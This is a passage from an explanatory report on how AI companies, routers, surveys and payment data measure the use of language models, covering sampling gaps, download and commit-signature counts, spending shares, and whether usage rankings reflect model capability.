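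API use has become slightly more concentrated in a few tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 28% of API traffic in August 2025, 32% in November and 33% in February 2026, the newest sample with detailed API results. On Claude.ai, the top ten fell from 24% to 19% between November and February. In *Learning curves*, which reports the February sample, Anthropic (2026) attributes part of that fall to coding work moving from the chat window to Claude Code, whose traffic it counts as API use.

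Claude Code complicates the API figures because Anthropic's classifier labels each Claude Code call as a separate task, so one job can appear as several tasks in several categories. Anthropic says this is why concentration in the API stayed roughly flat from November to February despite an influx of coding.

**Automation and collaboration.** The Index also sorts exchanges by how the person and the model work together. An exchange counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, or only passes back results for Claude to fix. It counts as augmentation if the user learns something, checks their own work or develops a draft with Claude. In the first API sample, from August 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business use was automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. The retailer's support assistant would count as automation because its program sends a question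 and uses the answer without anyone at the company reading it.

By February the automated share of API use had fallen sharply, which could have happened without companies changing how they use Claude. PPC Land, a trade news site, attributes the fall to how the study classifies workflows, and the growth of Claude Code may be part of the explanation. Suppose 80 of every 100 API records come from business programs, 90% of them automated, and the other 20 come from Claude Code, where developers step in more often and only 25% are automated. The overall share is 77%. If Claude Code grows to half of the records and both automation rates stay the same, the overall share drops to about 58%. A policy analyst who wants to know whether firms are automating more customer service would need separate data on the business programs.

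Single samples of Claude.ai traffic are also misleading. The share of conversations in which users gave Claude a task and left it to finish rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Someone extrapolating from the trend in August would have predicted a further rise.

Anthropic's API sample excludes Claude usage through Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, so the main study of how businesses use the company's models leaves out nearly half of its business by value. The excluded firms are probably more cautious about their data than the included ones.

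The timing of a sample can also affect its results. The February sample covers 5 to 12 February, when Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements brought in many first-time users and students in some countries were on holiday. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, while work stayed at about 46%. Anthropic (2026) replaced these one-week samples with continuous sampling in its June edition, the latest. In the new data, personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

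The June edition mostly covers what Claude produces in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, with little on the API. Explanations were the most common result, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15%. Among work conversations, those about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median, and a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median, so one app can use as many tokens as 15 explanations. This helps explain why programming has such a large share in OpenRouter's study, which counts tokens.

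**Geography.** Anthropic's country figures adjust for population:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

An index of 1 means a country uses Claude as much as its population would predict. Denmark's was 2.1 in November 2025. Between then and February, the 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%, so the gap between countries widened slightly. Differences between US states were narrowing, but Anthropic's estimate of when they would disappear moved from two to five years in the January report to five to nine years in the March one. Projections from three months of data can change that much. These country figures cover people who use Claude.ai, while OpenRouter's use accounts' billing locations, so a country's rank could differ widely between the two.

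### Personal ChatGPT accounts and Codex

OpenAI published its first large study of ChatGPT use in September 2025 and summarised it in *How people are using ChatGPT*. The study drew on about 1.58 million messages, according to the newsletter article *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Practical guidance, writing and looking for information together made up 78% of use.

The newest release of the OpenAI Signals data series, version 3.0, came out on 26 October 2026 and covers a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. A language model gives each message one of 23 labels, using the same instructions as the 2025 study. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 data files.

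| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Coding, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related, any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Coding's share of messages fell by about two-thirds, but the total number of messages was growing. If the total tripled over the 26 months, which is plausible given how fast ChatGPT's user numbers grew, the number of coding messages stayed level.

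OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only personal accounts on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes enterprise accounts, Codex, users under 18, and people who have deleted their accounts or opted out of training. OpenAI says the data likely underrepresent business and technical use. They also include no API traffic.

Leaving out enterprise accounts can make work use appear to shrink while it grows. Suppose 100 people each send five work messages and five personal ones a day from personal accounts, so work is 50% of the total. Then an employer buys ChatGPT Enterprise for 20 of them, and they send their work messages from there instead. The personal accounts now send 400 work messages and 500 personal ones, and work's share drops to 44%, although everyone uses ChatGPT for work as much as before. The 2025 study traced most of the earlier fall in work's share to changes in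 what existing users did, not to new users, and some of those existing users may have taken their work elsewhere.

Some coding work may have moved from ChatGPT to Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and contractors, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people outside software development. Inside OpenAI, Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for business tasks. Under the method used for the Signals data, each engineer who made that switch lowered the measured amount of coding and work on ChatGPT.

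Johnston and colleagues also estimated the size of tasks by having a model judge how long each request would take an experienced person. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), 25.6% of individual users had made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of work, nearly ten times the share at the start of the year. The estimates come from a 0.1% sample of individual users who allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

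Counting users who made at least one request worth eight hours of work puts someone who delegates a day's work every morning in the same group as someone who did it once. The count also rises when people send more requests. If one request in a thousand is that large, someone who sends 50 requests has about a 5% chance of making one, and someone who sends 300 has a 26% chance. Requests probably did become more ambitious, since models improved a great deal over those months, but the share of all requests that were worth eight hours would be better evidence of that.

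The study's most striking numbers come from OpenAI's own staff. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. Because these people work for the company that makes the tool and have colleagues who can fix it, their use can't show how much other firms use it now, though it may show where those firms are heading.

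### Whose requests each study counts

The share of use that goes to coding shows how far the samples differ.

| Sample | Date | Unit counted | Coding share | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (Aubakirova and colleagues) | Late 2025 | Tokens | Over 50% | Customers who go straight to a provider |
| Claude API (Anthropic) | November 2025 | API records | 46% | Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds |
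| Claude.ai (Anthropic) | November 2025 | Conversations | 34% | Coding through the API |
| Personal ChatGPT accounts (Rijo) | September 2026 | Messages | 4.6% | Enterprise accounts, Codex, the API |

Anthropic and OpenAI group some mathematics with coding, but that difference in categories cannot account for a gap of more than tenfold. OpenRouter serves developers, and it counts tokens, which gives long coding prompts extra weight. ChatGPT serves the general public, and OpenAI's sample excludes its product for programmers. Claude.ai falls in between because many of its early users were technical.

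The unit counted can change a result even when the output is the same. According to Anthropic's June edition, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post involves 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. For the same number of posts, counting users' messages makes blogging look 13 times as common in chat as in Claude Code.

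The samples also differ in who the users are. In September 2026, users with typically feminine first names sent 51.8% of the ChatGPT messages for which OpenAI could make that classification, up from 42.2% in July 2024. When Anthropic linked answers from its 2026 survey of Claude users to usage data, women were only 12% of the respondents. The survey left out infrequent users and depended on who replied, so 12% is not women's share of Claude's users. Still, a finding about how "people" use AI could differ greatly depending on which of these groups it describes.

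The furniture retailer's support assistant calls OpenAI's API directly, so its 10,000 questions a month appear in none of these studies. If the retailer's engineers write code with Codex on a company account, their work could appear in the study by Johnston and colleagues but not in the Signals data. The firm's staff enter OpenAI's main sample only through personal use of ChatGPT, such as when a salesperson asks for a recipe at home. More than 8 trillion tokens a day went through OpenAI's API in late 2025, and these studies cover only the part of that traffic that came through OpenRouter.

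A claim that people use AI mostly for programming, or mostly for advice, therefore needs to specify which users it covers. The findings that appear in all three companies' data are more reliable. Each company found that coding work is moving towards agents that take many steps, although one measured this in tokens, one in API records and one in active users. OpenAI and Anthropic both found that personal use of their chat products grew as the products reached more people. *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (OpenAI, 2026) has since made comparison a little easier by sorting work messages across nearly 100 countries into 165 activities from O*NET, the database that Anthropic also uses.

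### Who pays for the research

All of these researchers had a stake in the results. OpenRouter earns money when developers use several companies' models, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenRouter. Their study concludes that developers increasingly favour a mix of open-weight and closed models, which is a good reason to use a router. OpenAI's finding that personal use is growing helps its advertising business. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) made the same point about an earlier release. The Next Web similarly objected to the Codex study because OpenAI sells the product whose success it was measuring.

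Anthropic would probably rather report that Claude helps workers than that it replaces them, but it published the 77% automation figure and warned in its March report that coding's move from chat to the API may signal faster change for the jobs involved. Results that a company has reason to dislike deserve somewhat more trust. The larger risk of bias is in what a company chooses to study and which categories it uses, because outsiders can't reanalyze the conversations with different ones.

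Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that published analyses from AI companies often answer the company's questions instead of the researcher's, and that public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. In a pilot this year, it let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude use and do their own analysis, but Anthropic ran the data collection and gave them only aggregate results.

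## Checking with downloads, public code, surveys and spending records

Some evidence about developers does not depend on the providers. Package registries publish download counts, anyone can search public code, and pollsters and payment companies have their own data on what firms buy. These sources also have errors, but outsiders can often spot them.

### Package downloads and MCP counts

A developer who calls a model from a program usually installs the provider's software kit first. Python kits come from PyPI, a public registry, and JavaScript kits mostly come from another, npm. Both registries count how often machines download each package, so anyone can compare the daily downloads of OpenAI's kit with those of Anthropic's.

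Most of those downloads involve no new developer. Suppose the furniture retailer's build server reinstalls everything, including the kit, and runs tests whenever an engineer changes the code. Forty changes a day over 22 working days make 880 downloads a month. The live support assistant may answer all 10,000 of the month's questions with a copy of the kit it installed once. If the engineers set the build server to keep a copy too, the 880 downloads almost disappear, although the team is doing the same work.

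Mirrors, which are servers that copy a whole registry, inflate download counts, and so do packages that install other packages. LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' models, automatically installs OpenAI's software development kit, so a developer who uses LiteLLM to call Claude raises OpenAI's count.

PyPI's download records help expose these errors because they include the package version, the operating system and the program used to install it, and often whether that program ran on a build service. Mirrors fetch obsolete versions about as often as recent ones, whereas new developers mostly install the latest. A sudden fall in downloads can also mislead. For example, Anthropic has steered Claude Code users from npm to its own installer, and people who switch no longer appear in npm's count.

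Download counts for MCP have the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic said in December 2025 that the Python and TypeScript kits for MCP had more than 97 million downloads a month and that MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers. That is nearly 10,000 downloads a month for each public server. Some of the excess comes from private servers and applications that connect to servers, and much of it probably comes from automated builds.

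Server counts taken from directories include abandoned servers and duplicates, but miss servers that firms run only for their own staff. A researcher can find the dead entries by asking every listed server for its functions and seeing which ones reply. A reply shows that the server is running but does not show whether anyone uses it.

### Downloads of open-weight models

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, shows each model's downloads over the past month. It usually counts requests for one small file, so downloading a model split into fifty files counts once. A cloud server that starts with an empty disk downloads the model again every time it starts, while a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. Volunteers also publish compressed copies under their own names, and each copy has its own count.

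Repeated downloads raise the counts of small models most, since students and test scripts can run them on ordinary machines. Qwen is among the most downloaded families, but it took only 3% of US companies' spending on open-weight models in September 2026, compared with 61% for Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reported these spending estimates from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. A company that runs Qwen on its own hardware pays no model supplier, so the download and spending figures could both be right. The spending shares are also uncertain, because open-weight models make up only 4% of spending in a survey of nearly 400 people.

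### Signatures in public code

Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author to each commit (a saved change to a project) it makes, unless the user turns this off. Anyone can search for that line on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in February 2026 that Claude Code was writing about 4% of public commits there.

The estimate leaves out private code, where most professional work happens. GitHub reported that 81.5% of contributions in 2025 went to private repositories, so the 4% figure covers less than a fifth of contributions. The estimate also misses unsigned commits. If a quarter of Claude Code's public commits carried no signature, the true share would be 5.3%. Code that an engineer gets from an agent and commits by hand isn't counted either.

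Other errors push the number up. Agents often commit after every small step, so an engineer who used to commit twice a day may now produce twenty signed commits. This raises the agent's share of commits faster than its share of code. The signature also identifies the tool but not necessarily the model, since developers can run Claude Code on DeepSeek's models.

Comparisons between agents are weaker still. GitHub's coding agent proposes changes from its own account, which makes its work easy to find, while other tools leave marks that users can remove. If one agent's share of public code jumps on the day its maker changes the default signature, and no other indicator moves, the new signature probably caused the jump.

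### Asking developers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. It recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users are more likely to answer.

Stack Overflow also changed its survey questions in 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Until 2025 it asked whether people used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents at work and listed kinds to tick. It also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data now counts those who write code as a primary part of their job. The list may remind people of tools they had forgotten, and the new group may include data scientists who never called themselves developers. Any jump between 2025 and 2026 therefore mixes changes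 in behaviour with changes in the survey.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to a short survey in April used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in the 2025 annual survey. Daily use ranged from 28% among academic researchers to 52% among architects, with developers at 40%. Even the 28% is twice the overall figure for 2025, so a different mix of these groups cannot explain the whole rise. The April survey may still have attracted more enthusiasts within each group.

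JetBrains, which makes programming tools, weighted the 24,534 responses in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) by region, employment, programming language and use of its own products to make them more representative. The company warns that its customers may still have been more likely to take part. Weighting can correct the proportions of Brazilian or Java developers, but it can't ensure that those who answered are typical of those who didn't.

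### Asking buyers

Surveys of corporate buyers can cover private contracts that leave no public trace. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, publishes the best-known series. The December 2025 edition (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 495 US decision-makers at companies already using AI, run from 7 to 25 November with help from an outside research firm. Respondents estimated how much of their AI work ran on each model. Tully and colleagues weighted the answers by the size of each company's applications and checked the results against published company finances where they could. They call the result a share of spending, but it is based on executives' estimates of use, not on invoices.

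Menlo's newest figures, in Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), come from a survey that the pollster Morning Consult carried out from 8 to 26 September.

| Menlo survey | What the share measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Use | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| November 2025 | Estimated API spending | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| September 2026 | Estimated API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |

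Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) noted that their mid-2025 shares measured use, not spending. Anthropic's rise from 32% to 40% within months may therefore be partly due to the switch from measuring use to measuring spending. Both 2025 reports give OpenAI's 2023 share as 50%, one as a share of use and the other as a share of spending.

Menlo also changed how it defines its market total. Its 2025 total was $37 billion in the first report and $33 billion in the next, which counts only "deployment" spending. The difference matches the $4 billion that the earlier report assigned to training infrastructure. Dividing the new total of $177 billion by the old $37 billion gives growth of 4.8 times, while Menlo's like-for-like figure is 5.4 times.

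Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, instead found OpenAI in the lead. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the firm's survey of executives at 100 companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and puts OpenAI at about 56% of spending. Each investor found its own company ahead, but differences in who they surveyed and how they weighted responses could explain this without either having distorted its numbers. Menlo included startups and gave heavy users more weight. Wang and colleagues left out AI coding startups, which are among the heaviest users of Claude, and acknowledge that their respondents were not a random sample.

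When the leader changes from one survey to the next, the sample may be too small or too variable. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports VentureBeat's monthly survey of firms with at least 100 employees. Microsoft led as the main platform for running agents in the April–May survey, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. In August, OpenAI was the main platform at 53 of the 162 firms and Google at 39, a gap of nine percentage points. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the gap would be about 12 points.

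Buyers may also be changing their minds. In Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), 36% of the largest companies and 49% of smaller ones said they might replace a main AI platform within a year.

### Following payments

Ramp sells company cards and bill-payment software, so it can see what its customers buy. Its AI Index covers more than 85,000 US businesses. A business counts as an Anthropic customer in a given month if it made any payment to Anthropic that Ramp can identify from the merchant's name or the line items on a bill.

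Anthropic passed OpenAI on this measure for the first time in April 2026, with 34.4% of businesses to OpenAI's 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. The newest release, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), reports 44.8% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI in October. The measure counts a firm with one $20 subscription the same as a firm spending millions. The median paying firm spent $16.32 per employee that month, while the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from this panel.

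Ramp's customers are also keener on technology than most firms, as Ramp acknowledges. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) compares its own estimate that 50.4% of businesses pay for AI with the US government's 18.9%. Ramp (2025) had blamed the gap on the Census Bureau's question, which asked about using AI "to produce goods and services". The Bureau now asks about any business function, yet the gap is still more than 30 points.

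Industry mix alone can greatly change the measured adoption rate. In September, 79.9% of information companies on Ramp paid for AI, compared with 33.0% of hotels and restaurants. A panel split evenly between the two would show 56% adoption. If information companies made up only 5% of the panel, the same rates would give 35%. Adjusting for industry wouldn't make the panel fully representative, because restaurants that use Ramp may differ from those that don't.

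Others can easily leave out this limit when they repeat the number. A summary line in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, refers to "more than half of all businesses", although the data cover only businesses on Ramp.

Ramp's index misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, and it leaves out large companies that manage their spending elsewhere. It can also miss models that are part of a larger bill. Many companies buy Gemini through a wider Google contract, which may not list it separately. Ramp's article *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that only 4.5% of businesses paid Google for AI in January, while Menlo's respondents had put Google at 21% of API spending two months earlier.

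Early spending figures can also be wrong. Ramp reported a fall in adoption in the summer of 2025, then changed the software that identifies AI purchases because it had missed some API spending and new subscriptions (*Business AI adoption grew 2% in July*, 2025). Late bills also lead to revisions. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) raised the July figure for the top 1% from about $7,400 per employee to $8,000. A half-point change from the previous month in a first reading is therefore weak evidence of the market's direction.

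Okta (2026), which manages workplace logins, makes a similar index from application access records at more than 20,000 organisations. These can show an employee opening ChatGPT through a work login, but a program that calls an API with a secret key normally bypasses that login.

### The same month under different indicators

September 2026 is the latest month covered by both Menlo's survey and Ramp's data. The last column leaves out all other companies to make the rows easier to compare.

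| Indicator, September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic's share of the two leaders' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses paying the company (Ramp) | 43.8% | 40.6% | Not listed | 52% |
| Spending on tokens, week to 25 September (Ramp) | 51.3% | 44.2% | 1.6% | 54% |
| API spending, survey of 8–26 September (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% | 64% |
| Tokens used, week to 25 September (Ramp) | 56.1% | 40.2% | 1.5% | 58% |

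The first row counts customers, and a customer can pay both companies. The two percentages add up to 84.4%, but only 55.9% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.5% must have paid both. This means at least about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also paid OpenAI.

A provider can receive more spending than a rival that has far more customers. In December 2025, 36.8% of businesses in Ramp's data were OpenAI customers and 16.7% were Anthropic customers, while Menlo's survey from the month before gave Anthropic 40% of spending and OpenAI 27%. If both sets of figures are accurate and describe the same market, Anthropic's average customer spent more than three times as much as OpenAI's. The same calculation for September 2026 gives about 1.6 times. By then Anthropic had added many customers who presumably spent less than its early ones.

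The two weekly rows come from a smaller group of firms that track tokens with Ramp's software. In this group, a provider's share of tokens differs from its share of spending because prices differ. Between the September week and the week ending 23 October, OpenAI's average price per million tokens fell from $0.80 to $0.46, and Anthropic's fell from $0.73 to $0.61. Over those four weeks, Anthropic's share of tokens rose by 3.7 points, while its share of spending rose by 9.2 points, to 60.5%.

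The effect of price is clearer with open-weight models. Menlo estimates that they accounted for 19% of the tokens US companies used but 4% of their spending. 岳 gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of tokens would account for 4.2% of spending, which is consistent with Menlo's estimate.

Resale through the clouds probably explains part of the gap between Menlo and Ramp. An executive who answers Menlo's survey can include Claude bought through Amazon, but Ramp's token data come from the accounts that a firm has connected, so they could miss sales that Anthropic and Google make through the clouds. Timing could explain much of the rest. Anthropic's share of the two leaders' token spending on Ramp was 54% in the September week and 63% in the October one, close to Menlo's 64%. But the October week is a poor guide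 to the whole month, in which Kharazian found that token spending grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

The order is reversed among other kinds of customer, with OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. On OpenRouter, where most use came from outside the United States in 2025, 18.5% of requests in the week from 19 October 2026 went to OpenAI's models and 5.5% to Anthropic's. In VentureBeat's August survey, which leaned towards mid-sized firms outside the technology industry, 33% of firms named OpenAI as their main agent platform and 11% named Anthropic.

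### When agreement counts as evidence

Sources that seem to contradict each other may be measuring different things. Menlo Ventures reports that agents generate 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use on Ramp holds steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, and took this as evidence against agents working around the clock. If an engineer starts an agent on Tuesday morning and it runs until lunch, its tokens count as agent traffic and also follow the working week. The weekend drop is therefore good evidence against agents that run without anyone starting them, but weak evidence against agents in general.

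Agreement between sources can also mislead when they share data. The St. Louis Fed's chart and Ramp's index will always agree because they use the same data. Menlo's figure for agents comes from OpenRouter, so quoting both adds no evidence. Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz both checked their surveys against public revenue figures, so a match between either survey and a provider's reported revenue is not fully independent confirmation.

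A workable rule is to count two sources as separate evidence for a claim only if their data were collected separately, the most likely error in one would not skew the other in the same direction, and both measure what the claim is about.

By that rule, there is fair evidence that Anthropic led OpenAI in US companies' spending on models in September 2026. Menlo's likely errors come from whom it asked, how they guessed and how Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, weighted the answers. Ramp's likely errors come from bills it can't see, which probably include some of Anthropic's sales. Both may still lean towards firms that buy coding agents, since engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. The evidence that Anthropic had more business customers is weaker, because it comes from Ramp alone, and VentureBeat's August survey found OpenAI's agent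 platform at 75 firms and Anthropic's at 45.

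## What use can say about capability

Developers' choices carry some information about how capable models are, because developers compare models and lose money if they choose wrongly. But they also choose for price, speed and convenience, follow company rules, and can pick only from the models that providers sell them. Anthropic's lead in US companies' spending is therefore not enough to show that its models are the best.

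### Developers as testers

Before a furniture retailer picks a model for its support assistant, its engineers can have two models answer 500 past customer questions and compare their accuracy, cost and speed. The questions are private, so no provider can prepare a model for them. If thousands of firms do this, their combined choices reflect the results of all those tests.

Providers can influence public leaderboards more easily than usage rankings. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see two anonymous answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. A 2025 paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy then suggested OpenRouter's usage rankings as an alternative, in a post quoted in Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). Karpathy argued that OpenRouter's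 customers have real work to do and tests of their own, and are "directly voting for some combo of capability+cost".

Willison thought the ranking had one big weakness, because a single large customer could change it by switching models. Two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, supplied roughly 30% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week that April, so a new default model in either could have changed the ranking.

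### What happened after new releases

If developers moved to the most capable model whenever one appeared, each major release would take traffic from its rivals. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tests this with OpenRouter's daily token counts for 249 models from 11 January to 11 April 2025, comparing use before and after the release of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

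Developers adopted all three models quickly, and use levelled off within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its traffic mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama showed no obvious loss of traffic. The two Gemini models gained use without a visible fall in any competitor's traffic. Fradkin also found that popular apps used several makers' models at once, and concluded that developers see models as different products suited to different work.

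Developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini cost less ($1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3) and scored higher on the Aider polyglot coding benchmark (72.9%, compared with 60.4%). This is weaker evidence than it seems that use doesn't follow capability, because Gemini had been out for only 17 days when the data ended, and for part of that time OpenRouter offered only a free version with strict limits.

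Growth may also have hidden some switching. OpenRouter's traffic rose about fivefold over the three months, so a rival that lost new business to Gemini could have stayed level instead of shrinking. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), the larger study that replaced Fradkin's, found a similar pattern. Demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model flattened as Gemini 2.5 Pro gained share, though there was no sudden break at Gemini's launch.

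The study covers OpenRouter through 2025 and adds records of firms that used models on Microsoft's cloud. It supports the view that developers move quickly to new models. The ten models that led OpenRouter in December 2025, none of which existed in February, handled about 60% of its tokens, up from about 30% in September.

But most of that traffic went to models weaker than the best available. Demirer and colleagues scored models on an index that combines eight benchmarks. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but the median token came from a model that scored 0.44, and nine-tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or below. Programmers used models that averaged 0.51, and translators used models that averaged 0.32. In the 2026 journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis kept the finding that no model dominates across uses.

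Switching between two versions of the same model gives the best evidence that developers have found something more capable. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and use of the older model fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose. Since the maker was the same and the price barely differed, developers probably switched because they thought Claude 4 worked better. Some may have accepted an app's new default, though, and many stayed with 3.7.

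### Good scores, low prices and little use

Open-weight models offer a harder test because they differ so much in price. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combines OpenRouter usage and price data from May to September 2025 with several benchmarks.

| | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens | About 20% | About 80% |
| Average share of revenue | About 4% | About 96% |
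| Average price per million tokens | $0.23 | $1.86 |
| Score on GPQA (hard science questions), with closed models set at 100 | 90 | 100 |

Open-weight models took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed model's GPQA score in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. Nagle and Yue estimated that, after allowing for price and benchmark scores, open-weight models got 63% to 88% less use than closed ones. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions and coding at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 had far more traffic.

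Nagle and Yue then estimated how much users would save by switching from every closed model that had a cheaper, higher-scoring open-weight alternative. Their median estimate was about 70%, or $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. The dollar figure assumes that OpenRouter resembles the rest of the market, which they call a very strong assumption. Users could also have achieved some of the saving by switching to newer, cheaper closed models.

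These results fit two opposite views of how well use measures capability. Benchmarks may miss qualities that matter in real work, such as reliability over a long task, and developers may have noticed them. In that case, use is the better guide to capability. Or the open-weight models may have been as good, and developers stayed away for other reasons. Nagle and Yue list ten possible explanations and say they can't distinguish between them with their data.

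Blind votes on Chatbot Arena give a hint about capability, because voters can't see the brand. Open-weight models averaged about 97% of the closed models' rating. Ratings work as they do in chess, so a model rated 1,450 would beat one rated 3% lower in about 56% of votes. That difference is real but small, given that the closed models cost eight times as much. The votes mostly concern short exchanges, though, so they are weak evidence about long coding jobs.

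Open-weight models have since become much more popular on OpenRouter. According to NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report, the seven most-used models there all had open weights in 2026. Closed models still led in capability, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 61 on a leading index, four points ahead of the open-weight Kimi K3. Menlo Ventures' survey put open-weight models at only 19% of US companies' tokens in September. The models are equally capable on OpenRouter and in US companies, so the difference in share must come from the customers and their circumstances.

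OpenRouter cautions that the token totals in its rankings show how much a model is used, not which model is best for a task. In one week of November 2026, the leading version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 55.4 trillion tokens, about 3,000 times as many as the 18.5 billion processed by Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. Fable had only just appeared on the site, and many of its users buy it directly from Anthropic. But even a far smaller gap would be little evidence of which model could solve a harder problem.

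### Other reasons to choose a model

**Price and speed.** Many companies can host the same open-weight model, which lets researchers study price while capability stays the same. Demirer and colleagues found that when a host's price was 1% lower, its use was about 1.1% higher. Some of this response may come from OpenRouter's routing software, which favours cheap hosts, rather than from customers' choices. Across different models, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. A host that took twice as long to begin its reply also got about 9% fewer tokens.

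xAI won a large share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week of releasing Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025. It had made deals with coding apps and offered the model free in Roo Code. Use of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the best coding model then available, continued on its earlier trend. Many programmers who tried Grok probably did so because it was free in a tool they already used, not because they thought it was better than Claude.

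*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, found that older versions of Qwen stayed in use after stronger ones came out, and suggests that developers keep a version that has passed their tests. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports the same pattern on OpenRouter, where changing models is easy, and suggests that testing a new one may cost more than it seems. The retailer's assistant costs about $90 a month to run on GPT-6.1 Sol. A model at half the price would save $45 a month, which wouldn't pay for an engineer to rerun the tests and rewrite the instructions.

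**Trust.** A large firm may want a supplier it can hold responsible when something goes wrong. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that open-weight models still serve such customers poorly, and cites users' willingness to pay several times the open-model price as a sign of high switching costs. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign operatives could intercept their queries to a Chinese-trained model even if the organisations ran it on their own machines.

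**Approval lists and data rules.** In many firms, engineers can use only the models that the security or legal team has approved, so they can't use a model released after the last review, however good it is. Data rules can also rule out a strong model. A hospital that forbids sharing prompts with a model's maker could not use Claude Fable 5 through Google Cloud, even if Fable had scored highest in the hospital's own tests.

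### One doubled share, three explanations

Suppose an invented model called Heron handles 10% of a router's tokens in March and 20% in April. A headline says that developers have found a better model. The same doubling could come from a better model, a price cut or longer agent runs:

| | March | April: better model | April: price cut | April: longer agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's customers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
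| Requests to Heron | 2 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion | 2 billion |
| Tokens per request | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 11,250 |
| Heron's tokens | 10 trillion | 20 trillion | 20 trillion | 22.5 trillion |
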